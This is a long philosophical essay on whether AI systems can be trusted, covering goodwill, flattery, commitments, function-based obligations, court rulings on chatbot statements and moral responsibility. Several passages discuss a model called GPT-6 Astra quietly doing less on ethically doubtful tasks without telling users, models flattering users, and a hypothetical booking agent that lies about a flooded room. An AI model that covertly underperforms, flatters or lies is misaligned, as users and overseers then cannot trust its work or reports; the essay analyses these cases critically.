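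Such an experiment would not show that the model felt anything. Internal activity that represents sadness may represent the user's sadness rather than the model's. Lott and Hasselberger describe companion apps that sort a user's words or tone of voice into emotional categories and then adjust their replies, which an app can do without any feelings. Even if some pattern of activity made a model behave as sad people do, this would show only that the pattern affects behavior as sadness does, which would not answer Ryan's argument about feeling. But the experiment could still support the claim that a model has goodwill in the sense of conscientiousness, or that it meets Jones's later condition that the trustee treat someone's reliance as a reason.

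### Flattery

Marco's plan also shows that warm words don't always serve a person's good. Suppose the rent is too high for the café ever to make a profit. An agent that tells him the plan is inspiring will please him, but he may lose his savings if he goes ahead.

Language models are known to flatter. Their training favours answers that raters like, and people often like hearing that they are right. If raters give praise slightly better marks than criticism, training will favour praise, even if nobody intends it to.

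If the plan had been good, Marco could have learned nothing about the agent's motives from its praise. An agent that wanted him to do well, one that wanted his approval, and one that was only playing a friendly character could all have written the same reply. Their replies should differ when the truth is unwelcome. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's changing behaviour might come from a goal of pleasing the user. If they are right, the model has a stable desire, but that desire is directed at the user's reactions, which makes the model closer to a flatterer than to a friend.

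Helton's distinction between giving care and caring about someone applies here too. After a funeral, someone may need only kind words, which a flatterer can supply as well as a friend can, but Marco needs someone who will risk annoying him.

An agent that warned Marco would pass a test that the flatterer fails, but this wouldn't prove goodwill, because the agent might just be following a rule to point out financial risks. One could learn more by seeing what it did in situations its rules didn't cover. Suppose Marco mentioned in passing that he had stopped sleeping, and the agent suggested putting off the decision. If it regularly noticed such things, and did so when nobody would reward it, a wish for his good would explain its behavior better than a list of rules.

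### Whether to build machines with goodwill

*Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics of another theory of trust, reports the philosopher Song's argument that the goodwill account allows that a machine without goodwill today might have it later. On her view, current AI is only reliable, but future AI could be trustworthy if it had the right kind of agency and goodwill.

Nicholas Carroll thinks that people should avoid building it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises his paper *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, which appeared in the journal Philosophy & Technology. Carroll distinguishes three readings of goodwill, and each gives a different account of a trustworthy machine:

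- It is reliable and acts for reasons that have nothing to do with ill will. A bookshelf doesn't qualify, because the machine must be *capable* of acting from ill will and not do so.
- It is reliable because it has friendly feelings towards people.
- It is reliable because it treats the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act. This is Jones's later condition.

Carroll argues that current AI fails on every reading but that engineers could in theory build machines that succeed. He objects to building them because they could betray people. He imagines an artificial nanny that is fond of the children in its care. Even a firm disposition sometimes fails to show itself, and one morning the nanny might wake up "snarling misanthropically". This would betray the parents, which Carroll considers a deeper harm than a malfunction. Since people can choose what to build, he recommends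 a nanny that is merely reliable and can only break down.

This argument looks at what goodwill adds to the harm of a failure, but goodwill might also make failures rarer. Let q be the chance that a merely reliable nanny fails badly and D the harm it then does. Let r and E be the same quantities for a nanny with goodwill, where E includes the harm of betrayal. The nanny with goodwill is the safer choice if rE < qD, or

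r/q < D/E.

If betrayal makes a failure 50% worse, D/E is 2/3, so goodwill is worth having if it prevents more than a third of the failures. But a hostile nanny could also look for ways to do harm, whereas a broken one does harm only by accident. If that made E ten times D, goodwill would have to prevent more than nine in ten failures to be worth having. Carroll's case is therefore strongest where a machine that turned against people could do a lot of damage, which has little to do with how betrayal feels.

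Goodwill could prevent failures because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Baier's parents gave their child no instructions about sealed mailboxes. A machine nanny told to keep the children in bed until seven should still get them up if there is smoke. Its designers will probably have thought of fire, but not of every other emergency. A nanny that wants the children to be safe has a reason to act in cases they didn't consider.

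Goodwill can also be dangerous. The stranger who grabbed Baier in the library to teach her to be careful meant well, and a devoted machine nanny might keep the children indoors for years. Besides concern for the children, the nanny would need good judgement and respect for the parents' wishes. If it had feelings, it might also have interests of its own, and its owners would then have to consider what they owed it.

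Carroll's advice is easiest to follow for machines with narrow tasks. A phone's fingerprint lock doesn't need goodwill, and engineers can test it thoroughly on its one task. Developers can't test a language-model agent on everything users will ask of it, so "merely reliable" may not be an option. They also may not be able to choose whether it has motives. OpenAI didn't set out to make a model that would quietly do less when it had ethical doubts. If training can produce something like a motive without anyone intending it, developers who decide not to build goodwill could still end up with a machine that has other motives, and so with the risk of betrayal.

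## Whether a machine can take on a commitment

Hawley's account doesn't require the trustee to have any particular motive, so a machine without goodwill could satisfy it, but the machine would need to have a commitment. Suppose a hotel's booking agent, which runs on a language model, writes to Priya that it promises to keep her room until midnight. Her train is late, and because of the message she doesn't look for a room elsewhere.

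Priya could be counting on any of three things. The agent itself may now owe her the room. The hotel may owe her the room and only use the agent to keep its word. Or the agent may hold itself to keeping the room for her, so that it turns down another guest who offers double the price.

In people, making a commitment, owing it to someone and holding oneself to it often go together, but they don't have to. A night porter who has promised Priya nothing still has to keep her room if the hotel has promised it. A swindler owes his victims what he promised them, although he never meant to pay. A man who has resolved to run every morning may hold himself to it without owing it to anybody.

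### Commitments from a machine's design

One way to attribute commitments to a machine itself is to infer them from its design. On this view, a system for diagnosing cancer has a commitment to find tumours because its designers built it to find them. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) consider extending Hawley's account to AI in this way and raise three problems.

The first problem is bad design. If the designers of a system leave out any ability to recognise the simplest kind of tumour, the system still does everything its design requires, so it counts as just as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. The problem of bad commitments is worse. If the designers added an instruction to crash whenever the system encounters a simple tumour, it would keep its commitments by crashing.

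Hawley holds that people take on further commitments when they enter a role, so perhaps every cancer-diagnosing system takes on the commitments that go with being that kind of system. Simion and Kelp reply that these further commitments can't come from design, because only particular products have design plans and the general kind doesn't.

Their last objection is to Hawley's later view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A self-driving car that never accepts a request to go anywhere leaves no commitment unfulfilled, but Simion and Kelp think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts requests and sometimes fails. Hawley can reasonably answer that neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. On her view, a passenger has no reason to distrust the car that refuses every request, even though it is useless.

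The tumour cases are harder for her. Arguably, the company sold the system as a way to find cancer and so broke a commitment, whatever the design plan said, but that commitment belongs to the company rather than the system.

### Obligations from a machine's function

Simion and Kelp's own account replaces commitments with obligations. To be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and a stronger disposition makes a person or thing more trustworthy. The context determines how strong the disposition must be to count as trustworthy outright. It also determines which obligations matter, since a doctor's patients and her hospital's backers care about different parts of her work.

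On this account, machines have obligations because they have functions. A design function comes from what the designers intended, so a thing can have one even if it has never worked. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Nobody designed the heart, but a heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning, because pumping blood benefited our ancestors and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife has both kinds, since its maker meant it to cut and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well.

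When a system's design and its history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the history. This solves the problem of bad design. People keep building cancer-diagnosing systems because earlier ones found tumours, so a system that can't find simple tumours fails to meet its obligations even if it works exactly as designed.

The account is also meant to explain why official lists of what makes AI trustworthy include properties such as safety and explainability. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, since people need to know why a lender turned them down. A diagnostic system may not, because most patients would understand little of an explanation of complicated diagnostics. But lenders presumably keep using scoring systems because they predict who will repay, and it isn't obvious how that history could give the systems an obligation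 to explain rejections to applicants.

Carter (2023) makes a related point in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. The function of a diagnostic system is to represent something accurately, but most AI systems have other functions. The function of AlphaCode is to write useful code, and the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. If every function creates obligations that matter for trustworthiness, the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by showing them conspiracy theories. If only representational functions count, AlphaCode is no more trustworthy than the recommender.

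In their reply, *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion accept the first result. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching and has no obligation to discourage conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but carrying it out makes him a trustworthy gang member.

The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but that gives the man he has orders to kill no reason to trust him. In the same way, the company can count on the recommender to hold viewers' attention, but a viewer wants to know whether she can count on it to show her something worth watching. Having a function doesn't mean that a machine owes anything to the person relying on it. According to *Trustworthy AI*, Rune Nyrup would avoid this result by deriving a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the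 social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that moral norms would then apply to any factory machine that has replaced a worker.

### Whether functions create obligations

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. Choi imagines that a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and that this person survives thanks to her skill. Navigating is her function, both by design and by history, but she has no obligation to do it. If her function doesn't oblige her to navigate, it is hard to see why a satnav's function should oblige the satnav.

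Kelp and Simion answer that things ought to fulfil their functions only when they are working normally in normal conditions, so an uninstalled satnav isn't failing in its obligations. This doesn't help with Choi's navigator, who could be sitting in the car in perfect health and still be free not to navigate.

Carter offers a better defence, which is that Simion and Kelp need only the sense of "should" in which a heart should pump blood, and this doesn't require a mind. Perhaps the navigator "should" navigate in that sense too. But this "should" only sets a standard for how well something performs as a thing of its kind. Breaking a commitment also gives another person a complaint against whoever broke it, which doesn't happen when a heart fails to pump.

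The same difficulty affects Kelp and Simion's answer to Song, who objects that on their account AI could betray us. They don't find this absurd, because they think betrayal differs from disappointment in involving a normative expectation, and that functions justify normative expectations of AI. By that reasoning, a failing heart would betray its owner. Their second reply is to give up the link between trust and betrayal. People ordinarily say that they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and believers trust God while thinking that God could not betray them. This reply is more plausible, but it means that a function-based obligation no longer explains, as commitment does for Hawley, why a breach of trust can be a wrong.

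Song proposes that people trust whole networks that contain AI, provided that the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even if every part works well and every member capable of goodwill means well.

Choi also objects that trustworthiness can go beyond obligation. Suppose two devices navigate equally well, but only one is obliged to. The other seems at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion respond by imagining two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every Friday. A parent might prefer that nursery without thinking it more trustworthy. Hawley could similarly say that the device with no obligation is like the colleague who always brings too much lunch, since people can rely on the leftovers but have no claim to them.

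### Obligations that belong to the designers

Nickel's discretionary account of trust in AI avoids these problems. A radiologist who lets a diagnostic system decide whether a scan shows a tumour will say that the system should have found any tumour it misses. But the obligation to make the system good enough for the purpose belongs to its designers.

This puts the obligation on people who can have one. It also accounts for bad design, because designers who offer a system that can't find simple tumours have let the radiologist down, even if the system works exactly as they planned. And it fits the way people talk about the night porter, since Priya can say that he should have kept her room even though the hotel made the promise.

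A drawback of this account is that Hawley's theory requires the commitment to be the trustee's own, although it need not be made to the person who trusts. If the designers have the commitment, then on her definition the radiologist trusts the designers and merely relies on the system. Nickel can accept that the porter differs from the system, because the porter has obligations to his employer, and still insist that the radiologist has left the decision to the system alone.

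Language-model agents make it harder to say who has the obligation. The designers of a diagnostic system know what they are offering it for, but the company that developed the model behind the hotel's agent has never heard of Priya or her room. Its obligations to her can hardly include holding the room. If anyone owes her the room, it is the hotel, which put the agent in front of its customers. But nobody at the hotel decided to promise her anything. Whether the hotel is committed seems to depend on what the agent did when it wrote "I promise".

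### Whether a chatbot can give its word

Philosophers have written more about whether AI can assert things than about whether it can make promises. The two are closely related, since in both a speaker gives her word, either that something is true or that she will do something.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for an entity to be capable of assertion. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their job is to say how things are. It must also be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has completed only its first stage of training fails the descriptive condition, since it only continues text. A model further trained for correctness may meet that condition, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that it still can't be sanctioned.

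To apply this to promising, we would have to replace the descriptive function with something like the function of assuring people about what will happen. A booking agent's messages plausibly have that function, because the hotel uses them to let guests plan. So the difficulty would again lie with sanctions. Priya can leave a bad review, and the developer may then retrain the model, but this probably penalises the agent no more than adjusting a car's brakes penalises the car. A person who breaks a promise may lose something she cares about, such as her reputation. If an agent kept a reputation from one job to the next and acted to protect it, there would be a stronger case that people could sanction it.

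Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion about assertion by asking what people owe to chatbots. In a cooperative conversation, each speaker shows what Almotahari calls discursive respect, giving proper weight to what the other wants from the conversation and acting accordingly. This respect helps the conversation succeed, so anyone who receives it and doesn't return it is taking advantage of the other speaker. Walking away from someone in mid-sentence therefore calls for an apology or an explanation. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect in return. Users owe them none, so chatbots must lack discursive respect and can't be cooperative speakers. Almotahari argues that they therefore can't assert, because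 only something capable of cooperative speech can.

Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable when a video game rewards them for hurting a simulated dog, even though they know the dog isn't real.

The weak point is the inference that chatbots lack discursive respect because users owe them none. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small. If that is right, a user may owe a chatbot no respect simply because nothing can harm it. The chatbot could still be disposed to give weight to what the user wants, which is how Almotahari defines respect. Almotahari would answer that such a disposition isn't really respect unless it creates a claim to respect in return, but someone who thinks chatbots are cooperative speakers has little reason to agree.

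Even if the argument succeeds, a lack of respect wouldn't by itself stop an agent from promising. Swindlers don't respect their victims, but their promises still bind them. Almotahari can explain this because swindlers are *able* to speak cooperatively, and they exploit that ability. The question is whether Priya's agent has such an ability.

Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which are made on a person's behalf. Similarly, the agent's "I promise" might be the hotel's promise, as a printed voucher can be. Priya would then have a commitment to rely on, even if the agent, like the voucher, could not make promises itself.

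### Air Canada and later rulings

Courts have had to decide when a company must answer for what a chatbot says. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that even passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket in each direction and applied the day after buying the second. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

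Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

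Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise, though people often describe the ruling as holding the airline to its chatbot's promise. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and failed to do so, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put a person where they would have been without the false statement, rather than where they would have been if it had come true. In this case Rivers awarded the difference between the full fare and the reduced one, which is about what keeping the promise would have cost. But his reasoning would apply equally to an out-of-date web page, which doesn't make promises.

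The ruling also has limited authority. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step in law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that this small-claims decision doesn't bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested the point.

A Chinese court has since ruled on an explicit promise by a chatbot. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang challenged it, the app said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes the court as saying that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights"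 and so can't make legally recognised expressions of intent. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the court also held that the promise didn't bind the company behind the app. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

The two rulings can be reconciled. Both courts treated the machine as incapable of owing anything and considered whether the company had taken reasonable care. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, which customers expect it to get right. Liang had much less reason to think that a general-purpose app could commit its developer to paying him. Priya's case is closer to Moffatt's, since keeping rooms for late guests is an ordinary part of a hotel's business.

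In June 2026 a German court went further than Rivers in attributing a machine's words to a company. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich called these claims "the defendant's own statements" and held Google directly liable. The court rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google will challenge the judgment. The ruling concerns assertions, not promises, but it fits the idea of a proxy assertion well.

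Companies can sometimes disown what a chatbot says without harming anyone. In April 2025 a support bot at the coding company Cursor told a customer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a co-founder replied that there was no such policy and customers could use several machines. Cursor's customers were glad to lose the restriction, whereas someone had already spent money relying on the offer that Air Canada was taking back.

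None of these courts had to decide what a machine could owe morally, and a legislature could give machines legal capacity without changing how they work. But the cases show how Priya can have a real claim to her room without the agent owing it to her. On Hawley's account, she then trusts the hotel rather than the agent. She still has to rely on the agent to keep the room, and the hotel's commitment won't help her much at midnight if the agent has given the room away.

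### Holding oneself to a norm

Priya therefore has reason to care whether the agent will still keep the room when this becomes difficult. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether a system is committed to a norm without first establishing whether it has beliefs or feelings.

Being committed to a norm is different from tending to follow it. A woman can be committed to helping people in need even if she often fails to, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better. And someone who is likely to become addicted to social media isn't committed to using it. Fleig-Goldstein argues that commitment requires a *meta-reflective capacity*, the capacity to keep doing as well as possible when one's own limitations change.

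Let C be a system's constraints, such as its memory, time and available information. Let A(C) be the set of strategies available to a system with those constraints, and let V(s) measure how well strategy s achieves a given goal. A system is doing the best it can if it uses the strategy in A(C) with the highest V(s). It shows a meta-reflective capacity if, when its constraints change from C to C′, it switches where necessary to the strategy in A(C′) with the highest V(s).

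A chess program may have a rule of thumb that works very well when it can look five moves ahead. If someone upgrades it to look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule, it isn't making the most of its new resources. It made the most of its old resources only by luck, because it can't adjust.

A system with an unbounded capacity would keep doing its best no matter what anyone changed. Most commitments have limits, and Fleig-Goldstein measures their strength by the constraints under which they fail. Suppose one booking agent gives up Priya's room only if the reservation software crashes, while another gives it up if the software crashes or if a guest offers more money. The first agent is more strongly committed, because its commitment fails under only some of the conditions that defeat the second agent's. If one agent gave up the room only after a crash and the other only for more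 money, neither would count as more committed.

### Testing for a commitment

A tester would have to make the task harder and see what the agent does. She might cut off its access to the reservation software to see whether it asks staff to mark the room as taken. She might fill its memory with other requests, or have another guest tell it falsely that Priya has cancelled. She should also make the task easier, for instance by giving the agent train times, and check that it uses them.

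Good results after a change are evidence of a commitment only if the change made the task harder. Repainting the lobby, for example, doesn't test a hotel's commitment to keep a room. When performance stays the same, Fleig-Goldstein suggests checking whether the task became harder by looking for signs of extra effort, such as longer processing time, or for similar systems that fail under the same conditions.

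The prompt is the easiest thing to change when testing a language model's commitments, and a simple test is to include misleading information. GPT-3, a model from 2020, would say that 3 + 3 is 6, then apologise and change its answer to 7 if the user insisted. GPT-4 kept its answer of 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes GPT-4's consistency as a sign of a limited but real commitment to norms of reasoning. Some image generators failed a similar test. When a user asked for a room with no elephant, they drew one with an elephant, apologised, and drew another elephant.

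The test can also separate a weak commitment from a commitment to a norm with exceptions. Two vegans might both be willing to eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. One thinks this would be wrong but knows that she would give in. The other thinks veganism doesn't apply to emergencies. Training in self-control might change what the first would do, but not what the second would do.

GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance could be understood in two ways. The model may have a weak commitment to finishing its work, which fails when a task raises ethical doubts. Or it may hold itself to a norm of finishing only work that raises no such doubts. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap, which fits the second reading better because extra care should help a model that is merely failing to keep a commitment, but this evidence isn't conclusive. On either reading, the model wasn't holding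 itself to a norm of telling people when it was doing less than they had asked.

### Commitment or trained regularity

Developers train language models to follow norms by rewarding them for it, which may seem to produce only habits. Fleig-Goldstein compares the models to dogs. An owner can train a dog not to take food from the table, but the dog will usually take it if the food is tempting enough and nobody is there to scold it. The guilty look owners notice afterwards isn't evidence of remorse, since dogs also give it when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding.

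Some dogs resist a great deal of temptation, though, and Fleig-Goldstein counts these as having stronger commitments, even if training is the whole explanation. The strength of a commitment depends on how well the behaviour holds up, not on where it came from. Training can produce something sturdier than a habit, because a model that really wants to satisfy users can't simply agree with everything they say. This seems right as far as it goes. People also learn to keep promises partly through praise and scolding, and nobody concludes that adults only have a habit of keeping them. But a model that follows a norm in the situations its trainers rewarded, and abandons it when the wording changes, has learned only a regularity. Success in familiar situations, however frequent, can't show whether a developer has produced a commitment or only a regularity.

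A more serious worry is that the criterion is too easy to meet. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it went on working when someone unplugged it and ordered more bread when it ran out. Even a stream that finds its way around a rock might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. On this view, these things differ from people only in degree.

That may be acceptable when commitment means sticking to a goal, but it isn't enough for trust. Bernie Madoff overcame obstacles for years to keep paying his earlier investors, so he would count as having a limited commitment to paying them. Fleig-Goldstein says much the same about a system that recycles only to deceive people, and treats recycling as a subgoal of its commitment to deceive. Someone relying on such a system would want to know about the larger goal, and watching the system recycle under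 increasingly hard conditions wouldn't reveal that goal.

The criterion also leaves out the person to whom a commitment is owed. A runner may persistently hold himself to running every morning, but his neighbours have no complaint if he stays in bed. If the agent gives Priya's room away, it might be resourceful in finding her another, but to treat the room as something it had promised *her*, it would also have to recognise that her complaint is fair. Fleig-Goldstein concedes that language models are poor at this. They often use "you're right" and "I apologize" interchangeably, whether they have made a serious mistake or the user has just raised a new point, and it isn't clear that a greater meta-reflective capacity would be enough to correct this.

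## Whether a machine can be morally responsible for a breach of trust

Suppose Priya's train is late, and the hotel's AI booking agent gives her room to a guest who offers double the price. When she arrives, it tells her that a burst pipe has flooded the room. She can complain to the hotel, but nobody who works there knew about the other guest or the lie. She may want to blame the agent itself. If blaming a machine makes no sense, then on some normative accounts she was wrong to trust it.

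### Which accounts need a trustee that people can blame

On Holton's and Walker's accounts, trusting someone includes treating them as morally responsible, so trust in a machine is misplaced if the machine can't be responsible. Ryan agrees, and quotes with approval the condition that a trustee be "an appropriate subject of blame".

Other accounts require less. Jones's later theory, like McGeer and Pettit's, doesn't mention blame, but anything that can treat someone's reliance as a reason already has part of what responsibility requires. Hawley's definition doesn't mention blame either, though it would be odd to criticise something morally for breaking a commitment if nobody could blame it. Simion and Kelp's account and Nickel's discretionary account don't require the machine to be blameworthy.

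### Control, understanding and answering to others

Philosophers usually hold people responsible only for what they control. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained control as responsiveness to reasons. A night porter who sells Priya's room for a bribe has this control if a strong enough reason, such as hearing that she was ill, would have changed his mind. A man who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure lacks it, because no reason to keep still would have stopped him.

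In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and changing one's behaviour accordingly. People can have one ability without another. Someone may know that causing pain is wrong but be so bad at reading faces that he doesn't notice when he causes it.

Responsibility also seems to require moral understanding, which is more than obeying moral rules. Semler adopts a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar new case.

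Finally, when we blame people, we address them. If Priya blames the porter, she wants him to see that he has treated her badly, and he can apologise, offer an excuse or argue back. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that chatbots can take part in such an exchange. He follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers claim to be telling the truth, to be speaking appropriately and to be sincere, and that listeners can challenge each claim. In Monti's view, a chatbot has no experience of the world, no standing as its listeners' equal and no inner life to be sincere about, so its words only look like such claims. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people assess what a chatbot produces but the chatbot doesn't keep track of who is committed to what.

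Unlike a faulty lock, a language-model agent can reply to Priya's complaint and find her another room. It is less clear whether the agent recognises the complaint as fair. Fleig-Goldstein observes that models apologise in much the same way for a serious mistake as for a point they hadn't considered, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Different kinds of responsibility

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) points out that people who disagree about whether machines can be responsible often mean different things by "responsible". An act is *attributable* to someone if it shows something good or bad about them, such as cruelty. Someone is *answerable* for an act if others can ask them to explain and justify it. Someone is *accountable* for an act if resentment or indignation towards them would be fitting. Whether they deserve punishment is a further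 question.

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They describe a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Nobody is watching, and stopping or turning round would delay him, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, detects the same facts and does the same thing. If Travis is to blame because he doesn't care about the man, they argue, then Tesber is to blame as well.

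Altehenger and colleagues answer the obvious objection, that Tesber can't care or fail to care about anything, with a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy if its behaviour results from wanting something bad or from not wanting what is right or good, and wanting something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. Tesber's learning system treats profit as a reward and attaches no value to the man's life. Tesber therefore wants profit, and doesn't want to do right, in the same sense as Travis.

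This theory may make blame too easy to deserve. A shark also has desires and no concern for what is right, but few people would blame it for biting a swimmer. Altehenger and colleagues could accept that the bite shows something bad about the shark, or they could say that an agent must be able to grasp moral considerations to deserve blame, but then they would have to show that Tesber can.

Even if Altehenger and colleagues are right, attributability isn't enough for Holton's or Walker's account. They describe the blame that fits Tesber as a negative judgement combined with disapproval, without resentment. Priya could call the booking agent ruthless in this sense, but it would have betrayed her only if she also had grounds for resentment.

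### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines zombies that give to charity, insult people and respect rights. She argues that these zombies couldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms are like them in the respects that matter.

Véliz argues that responsible agents must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what it means to hurt someone. To understand that, they must know what pain is like, and something without feelings can't know this. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it moves *for* the reason she gave. An algorithm's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain, since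 someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has felt other pains.

Semler replies that knowing what pain feels like is only part of understanding it. A being without feelings could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler also doubts that a little experience helps as much as Véliz thinks. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and people can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer with no idea what its suffering is like.

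The octopus example is less persuasive than it looks, since people may care about an octopus's pain only because they have felt pain themselves. A being that had never felt anything would have to learn from others that pain matters. This could be enough to pass Hills's test if the being could explain why an act was wrong and recognise the same wrong in new cases. Véliz would say that the being had learned what people think about pain without appreciating why they think it. Semler admits that nobody knows of a being with moral understanding but without consciousness, and claims only that Véliz's side must explain why some experience is necessary.

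Véliz's argument is weaker for breaches of trust than for cruelty. Semler imagines a man who understands disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but who already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal. Much of what is wrong with the booking agent's conduct doesn't depend on pain. If Priya had cancelled her trip and never learned of the lie or the other guest, the agent would still have broken its word, assuming it could give its word.

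Véliz also cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. She concludes that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Semler answers that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may lack moral agency because of other problems governing themselves.

Some of Véliz's claims about algorithms no longer fit language models. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't assess the goal it was built for. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, points out that users can now try to persuade a language model with reasons, and that models weigh other people's interests when they give advice about personal conflicts. GPT-6 Astra tended to do less on work that raised ethical doubts, which also looks like a response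 to the purpose of the task. But none of this shows that a model feels anything, and Véliz thinks feeling matters most.

### Values that someone else put there

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), argue that a robot might not be responsible even if it had everything Véliz asks for. They suppose for the sake of argument that engineers can build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They think it would still matter how the robot came to have those values.

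Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works just as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every way that matters. Hakli and Mäkelä think an engineered robot is more like Beth than Ann.

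Human beings don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influences undermine autonomy only if they give someone a value she couldn't get rid of even if she tried. They imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary because of his upbringing, then loses faith in the work and becomes a peace activist. They argue that a robot, by contrast, would do nothing without some built-in goal, such as maximising a reward, and that it can't get rid of that goal.

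Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system trained with rewards, such as a language model, may not adopt the reward as its own aim. This doesn't fully answer Hakli and Mäkelä, who say that compulsion needn't come from anyone's intention. But if a process without intentions can compel, evolution seems to have compelled people to dislike pain and want company. Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to say that people, unlike robots, can revise enough of their other values. Yet they have already supposed that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it has most reason to hold.

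Beth's history also probably doesn't excuse her from keeping her promises. Suppose that after the brainwashing she agrees to read a student's thesis by Friday and spends the week on her own book instead. The dean is to blame for her obsession with work, but Beth could still have read the thesis, and the student would have good reason to feel let down. If so, someone can be responsible for a breach of trust even though her values aren't entirely her own.

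The argument is more useful as a question about whether present AI systems can examine their own aims and change them as a result. Ward knew of no tests of this. A machine that could do it would be more like the soldier's son than like Beth.

### Whether punishment could have any effect

Véliz also argues that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because locking it in a cell would take away nothing it values. The philosopher Robert Sparrow likewise thinks it is hard to hold robots responsible because they can't suffer.

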